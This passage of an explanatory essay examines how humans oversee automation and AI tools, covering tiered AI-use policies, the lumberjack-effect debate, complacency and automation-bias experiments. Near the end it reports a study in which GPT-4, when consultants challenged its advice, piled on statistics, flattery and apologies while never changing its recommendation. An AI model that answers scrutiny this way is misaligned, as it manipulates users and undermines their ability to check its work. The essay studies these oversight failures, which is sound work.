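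The figures in this example are invented. An editing tool makes 200 changes to a paper and gets 1% of them, or two, wrong. The author misses half of these errors, which leaves one undetected. A second researcher gets ten ideas from a model, and seven are bad. She fails to recognise 5% of the bad ones, which leaves 7 × 0.05 = 0.35 undetected errors on average. By this count, copyediting is almost three times as risky as idea generation.

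Suppose, however, that a missed bad idea does ten times as much harm as a missed bad edit, because somebody spends weeks working on it. If a missed bad edit does one unit of harm, the expected harm is 1 unit for the edits and 3.5 for the ideas, so the order of risk reverses. The order reverses whenever a missed bad idea does more than about 2.9 times as much harm as a missed bad edit.

Small changes in the story can reverse it again:

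| Invented case | Undetected errors, edits | Undetected errors, ideas | Harm, edits | Harm, ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper with 200 edits, and every idea that passes leads to a project | 1 | 0.35 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Thesis with 1,000 edits, and every idea that passes leads to a project | 5 | 0.35 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Paper with 200 edits, and only one idea that passes leads to a project | 1 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.8 |

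In the last case the researcher recognises all three good ideas and picks at random among the ideas that pass her check. A bad idea that passes her check usually does no harm, because she never acts on it. The level of automation and the tier are the same in all three cases. The order depends on the number of edits, the number of ideas she pursues, and the relative harm of a bad edit and a bad idea, which is probably the hardest to estimate. A bad edit that turns milligrams into grams in a dosing table could do far more harm than a bad idea that wastes an afternoon.

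### Why tiers might still be reasonable

A defender of tiers can answer that they were never supposed to rank errors. ACL's test for new ideas is whether they would deserve co-authorship or acknowledgement if they came from a human colleague. To be an author under the rules in Cahill and colleagues, a person must:

- contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data
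- draft the work or revise its intellectual content
- approve the final version
- accept responsibility for the work

Someone who meets only some of these criteria gets an acknowledgement. A human copy editor who made 200 small changes would normally meet none of them, while a colleague who suggested the research question could argue that they met the first. Putting copyediting at the bottom and ideas near the top makes sense for deciding who gets credit, regardless of how many mistakes the copy editor made.

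This is a good defence of that part of the ladder, but it doesn't explain why data analysis has no step. Under the authorship criteria, analysing data counts as much as conceiving the study, so a colleague who wrote and ran the whole analysis would have a strong claim to credit. ACL is also concerned with more than credit, since it wants authors to check low-novelty text.

Another reply is that a rule may use a rough proxy. An editor can't see how carefully an author checked a model's work, but the author can say in one line what she used the model for. Speed limits are also rough, since they apply equally to good and bad drivers, but they are useful because driving faster generally makes crashes worse. Tiers could work the same way if uses in the higher tiers caused more harm on the whole, even with many exceptions.

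There is some reason to expect that they do, because a bad idea or a bad analysis can ruin a whole paper, whereas a bad edit usually spoils one sentence. But this argument concerns only *c*. The number of outputs and the chance of missing an error may well be higher for editing, since an editing tool makes many changes and each one looks too small to check. Levels of automation are also only a proxy for risk, but they have been tested for longer. Experimenters have given people more and less automated versions of the same task and measured how they coped when the machine failed.

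## Does more automation make its failures worse?

Most of these experiments are relevant to the lumberjack effect, named after the saying about trees that "the higher they are, the harder they fall." *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a computer aid that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. A highly automated aid should help surgeons more than a simple one while it works, but leave them worse off when it fails.

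More automation can still be better overall, even if it makes failures worse. Suppose a highly automated tool saves a researcher two hours each time it works and adds 20 hours of work each time it fails. She breaks even if it fails once in 11 uses, because the ten successes save 20 hours. If it fails less often, she saves time overall. To choose between tools, she would need to know the size of the benefit, the size of the loss and how often failures happen. The main evidence for the lumberjack effect mostly concerns the direction of the benefit and the loss, and provides little information about their size.

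### Eighteen experiments

That evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, by three of these researchers and another colleague. They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation, on tasks such as process control, air traffic control and directing drones. All but four used students.

The experiments measured many things, such as the time to identify a fault or the accuracy of a decision, so the researchers grouped the results into broader measures. Routine performance was how well the person and the machine did the main task together while the automation worked. Return-to-manual performance covered only complete breakdowns of the automation. Situation awareness combined tests of what people knew about the task with mistakes that suggested they had lost track of it, such as following wrong advice.

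Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and then by result. They treated two conditions as tied on a result unless the difference was statistically significant.

They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It runs from +1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). Without ties, tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose an experiment tests three systems, and the most automated one does significantly better than the other two, which do not differ. Two of the three pairs agree with the ranking by automation, and the third is a tie. With the usual correction for ties, tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about .82.

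The last step was to average the taus across experiments:

| Measure | Experiments | Rose with automation | No clear change | Fell with automation | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | +.51 | < .001 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −.34 | .03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −.29 | .049 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −.24 | .056 |

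The researchers took this as fairly conclusive support for the lumberjack effect, although they were more cautious about situation awareness. The evidence that automation helps when it works is much stronger than the evidence that it hurts when it fails. The p-values for return-to-manual performance and situation awareness come from one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests, which look in both directions, would double them to about .06 and .10, both above the usual significance threshold of .05.

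The ranks also omit the size of the effects. If an experiment has two conditions and people are significantly slower with the more automated one, tau is −1 whether the delay is one second or ten minutes. A tie may mean that automation made no difference or that the experiment had too few participants to detect a difference. The researchers acknowledged that this coding might have understated the trends.

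The meta-analysis found no optimum at medium levels of automation, which matters for anyone hoping to set a safe limit. Each step up seemed to bring both a benefit and a greater risk of poor performance after a breakdown. Some earlier work had suggested that medium levels were best, because they gave much of the benefit and kept people involved, but this result led the researchers to doubt such simple rules.

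### A boundary between analysis and choice

They did propose that the step from analysing information to choosing actions was worse than the others. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this step, the average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, compared with +.51 and −.34 in the full set.

The suggested explanation draws on memory research, which has found that people remember things better when they produce them themselves. An operator who has to choose each action may keep a better grasp of the process than one who watches a machine choose. The researchers therefore recommended that people keep some part in choosing actions and carrying them out where performance after a return to manual control is a serious concern.

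However, only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, and the −.90 is the average of their taus. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) had a tau of −.816, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011) had a tau of −1.

The same three people wrote both papers, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. Two results from one group are weaker evidence than two from separate groups, because a group may reuse its equipment, tasks and measures. Reichenbach and colleagues were also studying how sleep loss changes the effects of automation, which is a special condition even for shift workers.

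The overall result is also weaker without the two papers. The other seven experiments that measured return-to-manual performance have an average tau of only about −.17, half the published figure. The researchers found the boundary after the main analysis, when they were searching for anything that might explain why some experiments showed a stronger trade-off. They also looked at training, expertise, the number of simultaneous tasks and display design, and a search like this can turn up a pattern by chance.

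If the boundary is real, the research tiers don't follow it. A literature summary falls on the safer side, but the "copyediting" tier includes both tools that rewrite a draft, which are on the riskier side, and tools that only underline weak sentences, which are on the safer side. However, two papers from one group are too little evidence for redrawing the tiers.

### Professionals in realistic simulators

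The meta-analysis also provides little evidence about experienced workers. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) looked separately at the four experiments that did not use students. Airline pilots did better with more automation when it worked. Air traffic controllers showed no significant effect on any measure. In the two experiments with military personnel, more automation made routine performance worse in one and did not change it in the other. Only the experiment with controllers measured return-to-manual performance. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that there was little evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work.

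These null results are not strong evidence against it either. One of the military experiments had six participants, and the other had three people in each condition. In the experiment with 20 air traffic controllers, people tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid (p = .14), but the ranking method records a trend like that as no effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning had more evidence from nuclear power plant simulators. They reanalysed four studies in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), a presentation whose title reflects their change of view. In one study, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. Experts looked for moments when operators were out of the loop and found 17 probable cases, but performance did not fall as expected. The study did not compare different degrees of automation, so it could not show whether less automation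 would have been better.

Another of the four studies shows how hard it is to assign levels. Three experts had classed six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm these classes by measuring what the plant's controllers, safety systems and automatic programs did and for how long. They found that the measurements could support almost any classification, depending on the formula used.

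The remaining two studies tested the lumberjack effect more directly. Nuclear operators follow procedures step by step, and a computer can take over some of the steps. In the first experiment, more automation made routine work more efficient and had no effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. But most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone and could choose not to use the automated procedures.

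The second experiment caused the dispute. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested eight licensed crews in a full plant simulator. Each crew worked under four conditions, from manual procedures to highly automated ones. They began with a routine half-hour test of the system that releases excess pressure, which involved opening and closing 16 valves. One valve failed, which left a larger relief valve stuck open. The crew had to notice this and close a second valve to block the leak. Later, a fault elsewhere in the plant brought the pressure system into use again. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the same problem a third time.

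More automation did not make the crews significantly slower or worse at dealing with the stuck valve, and it did not change their workload. Their situation awareness improved, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens and colleagues did not accept this as a proper test, partly because an experiment with only eight crews can easily miss a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their conclusion. They added data from two further scenarios, which gave the analysis much more statistical power, and still found no effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). This answers the statistical objection well for these crews and procedures, although the power of a test depends on how large an effect one expects.

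The objection to the measure of situation awareness is harder to dismiss. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. By the time they gave the ratings, the crew might also have worked out what had gone wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that process control has no fully validated measure of situation awareness, and that the meta-analysis had also accepted indirect signs of it. Both points are fair, but importance ratings still aren't good evidence that automation kept the crews better informed.

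The operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack effect. As automation increased, they reported poorer cooperation with it and more trouble with being out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues wanted to give these ratings more weight, while Jamieson and Skraaning thought they might reflect unfamiliarity with the new system. Professionals may notice a real problem before it affects their performance, but they may also dislike a tool that does no harm.

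The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it could test only half of the trade-off. It gives a reason to doubt that the student results apply to trained crews, but it doesn't show that automation is harmless when it fails.

### What counts as a failure?

Wickens and colleagues had another objection, which matters more for AI than the others. The fault was in one of the plant's valves, and the automated procedure system still worked. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support system disappears or gives bad advice. A system that still helps operators manage a fault might well improve their response, and a more automated version might improve it further.

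The automated procedure sent the valves a command to reset, but one did not close. The conditions for the next step were therefore not met, and the procedure could not continue. To the operators in the control room, that could look very much like a failure of the automation.

The same two researchers took up this problem in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which argues that both very narrow and very broad definitions of failure make predictions about human performance hard to test. They proposed three main types:

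- **Elementary failures.** A single function stops working, for instance because it loses power.
- **Systemic failures.** The automation follows its instructions but something around it is wrong, such as a faulty sensor that feeds it false readings.
- **Breakdowns in interaction.** The automation's design leaves people unable to tell what it is doing, for instance because it has switched to a hidden mode.

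Fifteen commentaries followed. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to broaden the idea further, to failures in systems of many people and machines. A prominent defender of the lumberjack effect agreed that the stuck valve was a realistic kind of failure, but thought the nuclear experiment was too small and its measure of situation awareness too poor. She also pointed out that nobody had shown that people respond differently to different types of failure.

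Few experiments could show this, because most test only a narrow range of failures. One commentary examined studies of automated driving and found only two that involved systemic failures. Yet such failures are common in desk work. For example, if a hospital exports the same patients twice, an analysis script that does exactly what the researcher asked will count them twice and give a wrong result.

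Part of the disagreement was about the burden of proof. Defenders considered the lumberjack effect probabilistic, so a few experiments that failed to find it would not refute it. They also pointed to real accidents with experienced crews. In Gawron's list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, 58% involved people who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the effect was supposed to hold generally, and that its defenders should either demonstrate it in realistic settings or specify where it applies.

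The accidents show that experts can lose track of what automation is doing, sometimes with terrible results. But they can't establish that the danger rises with each degree of automation, because a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which automation prevented one. It also doesn't show how the same crews would have coped with a less automated aircraft.

### A newer test with 204 students

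Partial failures are closer to how AI tools usually go wrong, and one experiment studied them. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students managed simulated air traffic and had to prevent conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft that would come too close to each other.

Half of the students used a system that highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the student had to judge each one and move an aircraft if necessary. The other half used a system that resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. The two systems fall on either side of the proposed boundary between analysing information and choosing actions.

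Each student faced 30 conflicts in three half-hour sessions. The automation handled 24 correctly and missed the same six in both groups. When it missed one, the screen still showed the automation as active, so the students had to find the problem themselves.

Participants with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflicts the automation missed. This moderate effect fits the lumberjack prediction, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved (p = .14). The less automated group also raised more false alarms about aircraft that would have passed safely, so keeping people involved had a drawback too. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness or routine conflict detection, so they did not test the rest of the trade-off.

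During the task, the students rated their workload, tiredness and trust in the automation every three minutes, on scales from 1 to 10. A student was about 1.75 times less likely to catch a conflict that the automation missed when her workload was one point above her own average, and about 1.4 times less likely when her tiredness rose by one point. Higher trust than usual went with *better* detection, although the group's earlier experiment had found that rising trust slowed people down. Accounting for the degree of automation did not improve these predictions. A rule based only on how much the machine does would therefore leave out conditions that affect whether the person catches its errors.

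### From the control room to the desk

The meta-analysis measured how well people worked manually after their automation failed completely. The closest equivalent in research is a chatbot outage. If a chatbot goes down on the morning of a deadline, an author who normally has it write whole drafts may well struggle more than one who uses it for suggestions. But she knows that it is down, she can wait on most other days, and the outage cannot put a false result into her paper.

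A tool that keeps working but gets something wrong is more dangerous than one that stops working. The meta-analysis counted some errors of this kind, such as missing a problem that the machine did not flag, under situation awareness. The situation-awareness figure of −.29 is therefore more relevant to AI errors than the −.34 for return-to-manual performance, but it is weaker and combines such errors with tests of what people knew.

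Griffiths and colleagues offer a closer comparison, but their clearest result is the less important one for most research. Twelve seconds makes no difference to a paper due next month, though it can matter a great deal when two aircraft are converging. For the paper, the important question is whether the author catches the error at all, which is *m* in the expression for expected undetected harm. The experiment found no clear effect of automation on that. A larger experiment might find one, and authors might behave differently from students watching a radar screen.

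An author who isn't working against a clock has more time to check, but also less pressure to do so. In the simulation, an alert sounded if two aircraft came too close, so students eventually learned of a conflict they had overlooked, but no alert sounds when a script drops 40 patients from a study. The paper may be reviewed and published, and other researchers may build on it, before anyone notices.

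The students could also check the automation against the original information, because both systems kept the two aircraft on the map with their altitudes, speeds and paths. A researcher who reads an AI summary of 15 papers may never see the 65 that the tool discarded. Checking the tool's work is much harder for her, even though a summary is at an earlier stage of automation than a system that moves aircraft by itself. The degree of automation doesn't measure whether users can still see the evidence they need for a check.

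Experience with failures could change the result too. The students met six failures in 90 minutes, and people often become better at spotting failures after the first. An office worker might see only one serious error in months of use. Experienced operators also often learn which situations are risky with familiar equipment, but participants in most experiments can't, because the failures are distributed at random.

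AI tools may be hard to learn in this way. *Configuration Work* (2025), a study of language models in the workplace, found that the models kept surprising people even after repeated use. The surprises made users feel that they could not master the tools, and they settled for results that were good enough. Depending on the task, that could mean sensibly limiting effort or accepting mistakes.

There is direct evidence that people over-rely on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that Bainbridge's ironies also apply to AI agents, since continued use can weaken the abilities people need for oversight. Both papers give good reasons to worry about oversight,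 but neither establishes that people miss more errors when the same tool is more automated.

A direct test would give three groups of researchers the same dataset and question. One group would get suggestions for each line of code, another a finished script, and the third an agent that runs the analysis and reports the answer. Each version would contain the same planted mistake, and the experimenters would count how many people caught it before submitting their results. If the third group missed the mistake more often, an agent's errors might be harder to recognise, or people might inspect less of an agent's work. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenters would also need to record how much of the work each person inspected.

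## Do people check less when AI does more?

A researcher may miss an AI's mistake because they didn't check the output, or because they looked at the mistake and didn't recognise it. Most experiments count missed errors without recording where people looked, so there is less evidence about how often people check than about how often they miss mistakes. Human-factors researchers have a fairly convincing explanation of why people stop checking.

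### Where attention goes

People with several tasks can't watch them all at once. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* explains complacency as a shift of attention from automated tasks that have been going well to tasks people have to do by hand. Each stretch without a visible problem makes the shift seem more sensible. An error they miss looks to them like a correct result, so their trust can keep growing while the machine gets things wrong. Researchers call this "learned carelessness". If they notice a failure, their trust drops and then slowly returns.

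Expertise helps people notice automation failures but doesn't prevent complacency. In a 1998 experiment, pilots with about 440 hours of flying noticed more failures than people who weren't pilots, but both groups showed complacency. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air traffic controllers had a device that pointed out conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end of the simulation, far fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they worked by hand.

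People can use the attention they withdraw from an automated task to do other tasks better. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had adults do three tasks at once on a screen: keep a moving target centred with a joystick, watch four gauges, and move fuel between tanks. When a computer took over the gauges or the fuel for ten minutes, people tracked the target more accurately, although this benefit tended to fade with practice. But they supervised the automated tasks less well. Afterwards they reported noticing only half of the small irregularities in the automated tracking, 40% of those in the gauges and 25% of those in the fuel system, though they may have noticed others and forgotten them.

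### Same automation, different checking

A second experiment in the same report tested whether the machine's track record affects how well people supervise it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) continued this work with 40 people in two experiments, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. In the set-up described in the 1992 report, 24 adults did the tracking and fuel management by hand while a computer monitored the gauges.

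Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer on one of the gauges drifted off centre. Normally the computer lit a red warning and fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. The researchers told participants that the automation was not completely reliable and told them to catch whatever it missed. They also told participants to focus on the other two tasks.

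| Condition | Faults the computer caught in ten minutes | Faults left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 of 16 | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 of 16 | 7 |
| Alternating reliability | 14, then 9, or the reverse | 2, then 7, or the reverse |

In the first ten minutes, the constant-reliability and alternating-reliability groups did not differ significantly in how many of the automation's missed faults they caught. After 40 minutes, the alternating-reliability group was catching more than 80% of them, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

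People did not monitor the constant automation significantly better when it caught only 9 faults than when it caught 14, even though the worse system left them seven missed faults to deal with every ten minutes. The researchers suggested that people form an early opinion of a machine and stop revising it if the machine keeps behaving in the same way. But the experiment had only 24 participants spread over these conditions, so it could have missed a real effect of the error rate.

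Missing a fault does not by itself prove complacency, because a person busy tracking with a joystick cannot watch the gauges constantly. But the people whose automation alternated in reliability had the same three tasks and caught far more faults, with no significant loss in tracking. The others could probably have checked more without tracking much worse.

Workload mattered too. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave people only the gauges to watch, the participants caught the failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. The computer did the same job with the same authority in all these conditions, so neither a level of automation nor a tier of use would distinguish between them.

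### What a check costs

Reading a gauge takes a second, but checking a diagnosis or a statistical model can take hours. When checking is this demanding, people may over-rely on a machine even if they have nothing else to do. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 papers on automation that led to errors, selected from 890, and rated how complex it was to verify the machine's output in each task. Contrary to the usual view in human factors, they found automation bias in people who had only one task to do. The tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and their outputs were hard to verify.

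The review's evidence is only suggestive, because few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition. Lyell and Coiera also included only tasks that participants could do by hand and whose automated results they could verify. Many uses of AI in research would not meet these criteria, because researchers also ask AI for work they could not have done themselves.

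People can check too little even if nobody overestimates the machine, because checking takes their own time while missed errors also waste other people's. As an invented example, suppose a check takes a researcher two hours and catches half of all errors, and each missed error wastes 40 hours. Checking saves time overall if more than 10% of outputs are wrong, since at 10% it saves as much time as it takes (0.1 × 0.5 × 40 = 2 hours). But if only 8 of the 40 hours are hers and other laboratories lose the rest, checking saves *her* time only if more than half of the outputs are wrong. At an error rate of 20%, a check saves an average of four hours for the two it takes, but she still has a selfish reason to skip it.

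Lin and Sohail argue in *Recalibrating Academic Expertise in the Age of Generative AI* that when an AI keeps producing satisfactory work, checking it starts to feel more burdensome, so researchers check less. Each check takes as long as before, but a researcher who has found nothing wrong in the last 20 scripts may see the next check as a waste of time. This is an argument about how habits form, and they did not test it on researchers.

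### A log of who checked

One experiment recorded checking directly. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) analyses how 120 Australian medical students prescribed drugs for imaginary patients on a simulated system. One drug on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient. The students could look up any drug in a reference built into the system. The system logged what they opened and for how long.

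Each student worked with correct alerts, with incorrect alerts and with none. The incorrect alerts missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one. The researchers had warned the students that alerts could be wrong and that they should follow the reference if the two conflicted.

In cases where students opened at least one reference, they spent 34% of their time reading references when they had no alerts, 18.2% when the alerts were correct, and 26.6% when the alerts were incorrect. Students who missed the dangerous drug also spent a smaller share of their time reading than those who caught it.

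The alerts affected where students looked as well as how long they read. When the system failed to flag the dangerous drug, fewer students opened its reference page than when there were no alerts. When the system flagged the drug correctly, about as many opened the page as without alerts. Students seem to have taken a missing alert as a sign that there was nothing to look up. An AI summary that highlights three doubtful studies out of 15 could likewise make readers less likely to check the other 12.

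With incorrect alerts, 46% of students missed the dangerous drug despite opening the page that described the problem, compared with 35% without alerts. People can look at information without taking it in, so a log of opened files would overstate how much they checked.

The experiment also casts some doubt on explanations based on workload and difficulty. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an earlier report on the same students, found that neither interruptions nor more complex cases affected the number of automation-bias errors. The complex cases required more checks because they had eight drugs instead of three, but each check was still a short read, so the experiment may not have tested what happens when a single check is hard. A further analysis found that students who missed dangerous drugs experienced lower mental load than those who caught them, perhaps because checking takes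 effort.

### Taking a chatbot's answer

Unlike a medication alert, generative AI can supply a whole answer and reasons for it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting such answers with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They ran three experiments in which 1,372 people worked on short problems that had tempting wrong answers. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When asked what the ball costs, many people say ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

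In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and a tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

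| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The figure of 79.8% exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because some of the people who followed its wrong answers would have made the same mistakes anyway. Those answers were the ones that people tend to give by themselves, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, because the study randomized both who had access to a chatbot and which of its answers were wrong.

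About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, yet people with access to it averaged roughly 51% correct, five percentage points more than people without it. Relying on it heavily was therefore not obviously a bad policy. If people had used it in the same way whatever its accuracy, they would have done better than those without it as long as it was right more than 36% of the time. They could have improved further by catching more of its errors. Average performance can therefore rise even when people check poorly, and a laboratory that measures only its output may not notice the problem.

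Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. Their average confidence was 77%, against 65.3% for people who worked alone, and those who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. This matters because people usually check an answer when they doubt it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which held even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. One of Shaw and Nave's later experiments added time pressure, and the other paid people for correct answers and gave them immediate feedback. In both, people still did worse when the chatbot was wrong.

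Specialists follow bad advice too, not just people solving one-minute puzzles they have no training in. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

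Experience gave substantial protection, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of those cases wrong. Correct suggestions probably raised the first figure in each pair, so the difference doesn't measure harm alone. The experiment doesn't show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed, because every radiologist saw them.

Fluent writing may make people check less. Lin and Sohail point out that a search engine returns fragments that the reader has to put together, whereas a chatbot returns what looks like a finished expert argument. They cite research in which people overestimated the accuracy of language models and gave weight to the length of an explanation. But *Augmentation or erosion?* found no studies that directly tested whether fluent, assured language increases automation bias, so it calls this only a plausible concern.

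### Asking the AI if it is sure

Some people do try to check by questioning the chatbot. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study by Randazzo and colleagues in which 72 management consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the replies.

When consultants asked for justification or pointed out a problem, GPT-4 tended to produce more statistics supporting its original recommendation. If they pressed further, its replies contained apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the recommendation stayed the same. Its replies to further questions used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. Randazzo and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing".

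There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Stackpole (2026), summarizing the study for *Harvard Business Review*, reports 244 consultants, perhaps because only 72 of them tried to validate the answers. Downes, a commentator on educational technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the business problem had a correct answer. If it didn't, the recommendation the model kept defending was not necessarily wrong. We also can't tell from the replies alone how much the persuasion changed the consultants' decisions.

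Even so, the study identifies a real weakness in asking a chatbot to check its own work. Its second answer is not independent of its first. An author who asks it whether a reference exists may get a confident "yes", while a search of the journal's website would settle the question. Asking the chatbot takes effort and reassures her, but it may barely change *m*, the chance that she misses an error. The study therefore recommends checking facts outside the chat.

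### What people say about their own checking

Surveys cover a wider range of real work than experiments do. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues collected 936 examples of how 319 knowledge workers used generative AI in their jobs. Workers who had more confidence in the AI for a task reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Workers also said their thinking had shifted towards verifying information and fitting the AI's answers into their work.

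The survey records people's own accounts of their thinking, and it cannot show what caused what. Someone may trust an AI with a task because the task is easy, and easy tasks need less thought. People can also be wrong about their own behaviour. In one simulator experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power.

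Shaw and Nave offer some behavioural support. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following the chatbot's wrong answers. The air-traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues seems to show the opposite, since students caught more of the automation's misses when their trust was above their own average. But that experiment compared each student at different moments, whereas Shaw and Nave compared different people. General trust in AI may lead people to follow bad advice even if a temporary rise in trust does no harm.

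### What a tier records

None of these experiments on generative AI varied how much the AI did while keeping its accuracy the same. The medical students spent less of their time on references when they had alerts, which suggests that some automation can reduce checking compared with none. This does not show that people check a finished script less than a list of suggestions. The air-traffic experiment came closer to testing this, but found no clear effect on how many errors people caught.

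An AI that does more could still reduce checking indirectly. A finished script takes longer to inspect than one suggested line, and an agent that works overnight lets its user fill the day with other tasks. But those effects would depend on the script's length and how busy the user is. Research policies mostly record the task, and sometimes the tool. Both are only loosely related to the likely causes of poor checking.

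| Possible cause of less checking | Kind of evidence | What the name of the task reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Steady past performance | Behaviour in a simulator | Nothing about the user's experience with the tool |
| Competing tasks | Behaviour, with mixed results | Nothing |
| Confidence in the AI | Self-reports, and trust scores compared with behaviour | Nothing |
| Cost of a check | A review of experiments, few with a tested control comparison | A rough idea |
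| Fluent output | Mostly argument and indirect evidence | Whether the output is likely to be prose |

Tiers capture the effort of checking AI's work better than they capture other sources of risk. A policy that puts analysis in a higher tier than copyediting, for example, reflects a real difference in that effort. But the effort also varies a lot within the same kind of task. A literature summary that links each claim to its source sentence is much quicker to check than one that lists 15 papers at the end.

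Tiers also don't capture differences between users of the same tool. Suppose two doctoral students each have a model write the code for a survey analysis. One started using the model last week, has already caught it dropping respondents, and has the afternoon free. The other has used it for a year without noticing a mistake and has a grant application due at five. Both would declare the same use of AI, but the second student is probably much more likely to miss an error in the code.

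## Does skill decay depend on how much is handed over?

A researcher who checks AI-written code as carefully as ever may still miss more errors each year, because she no longer writes code and is forgetting how. If skills fade in proportion to the work people hand over, low-tier uses such as copyediting should be fairly safe, and agents that run whole studies should do the most damage.

A direct test would need several groups of people, each using a version of a tool with a different level of automation for months and then working without it. The main studies of lost skill have simpler designs. Most compare people who had automation with people who didn't, or the same people before and after they had it, and some can't distinguish skills that people lost from skills they never had.

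### What airline pilots forget

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from one point on the route to the next. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and scored how well the pilots coped.

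The pilots mostly kept their hand-flying skills. Only two of the 16 ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to move the controls. Yet when the pilots flew the arrival without either, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses. They missed seven of 48 assigned speeds, compared with four on full automation, but the difference was not significant. This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected physical skills to fade as well as mental ones.

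The pilots did much worse at navigation, which none of them practised without the computer. All but one could still tune the radio equipment, but seven misplaced the point where a pilot who can't land must break off the approach, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot finished the exercise without a recorded error. The pilots remembered how to operate the equipment, but often failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

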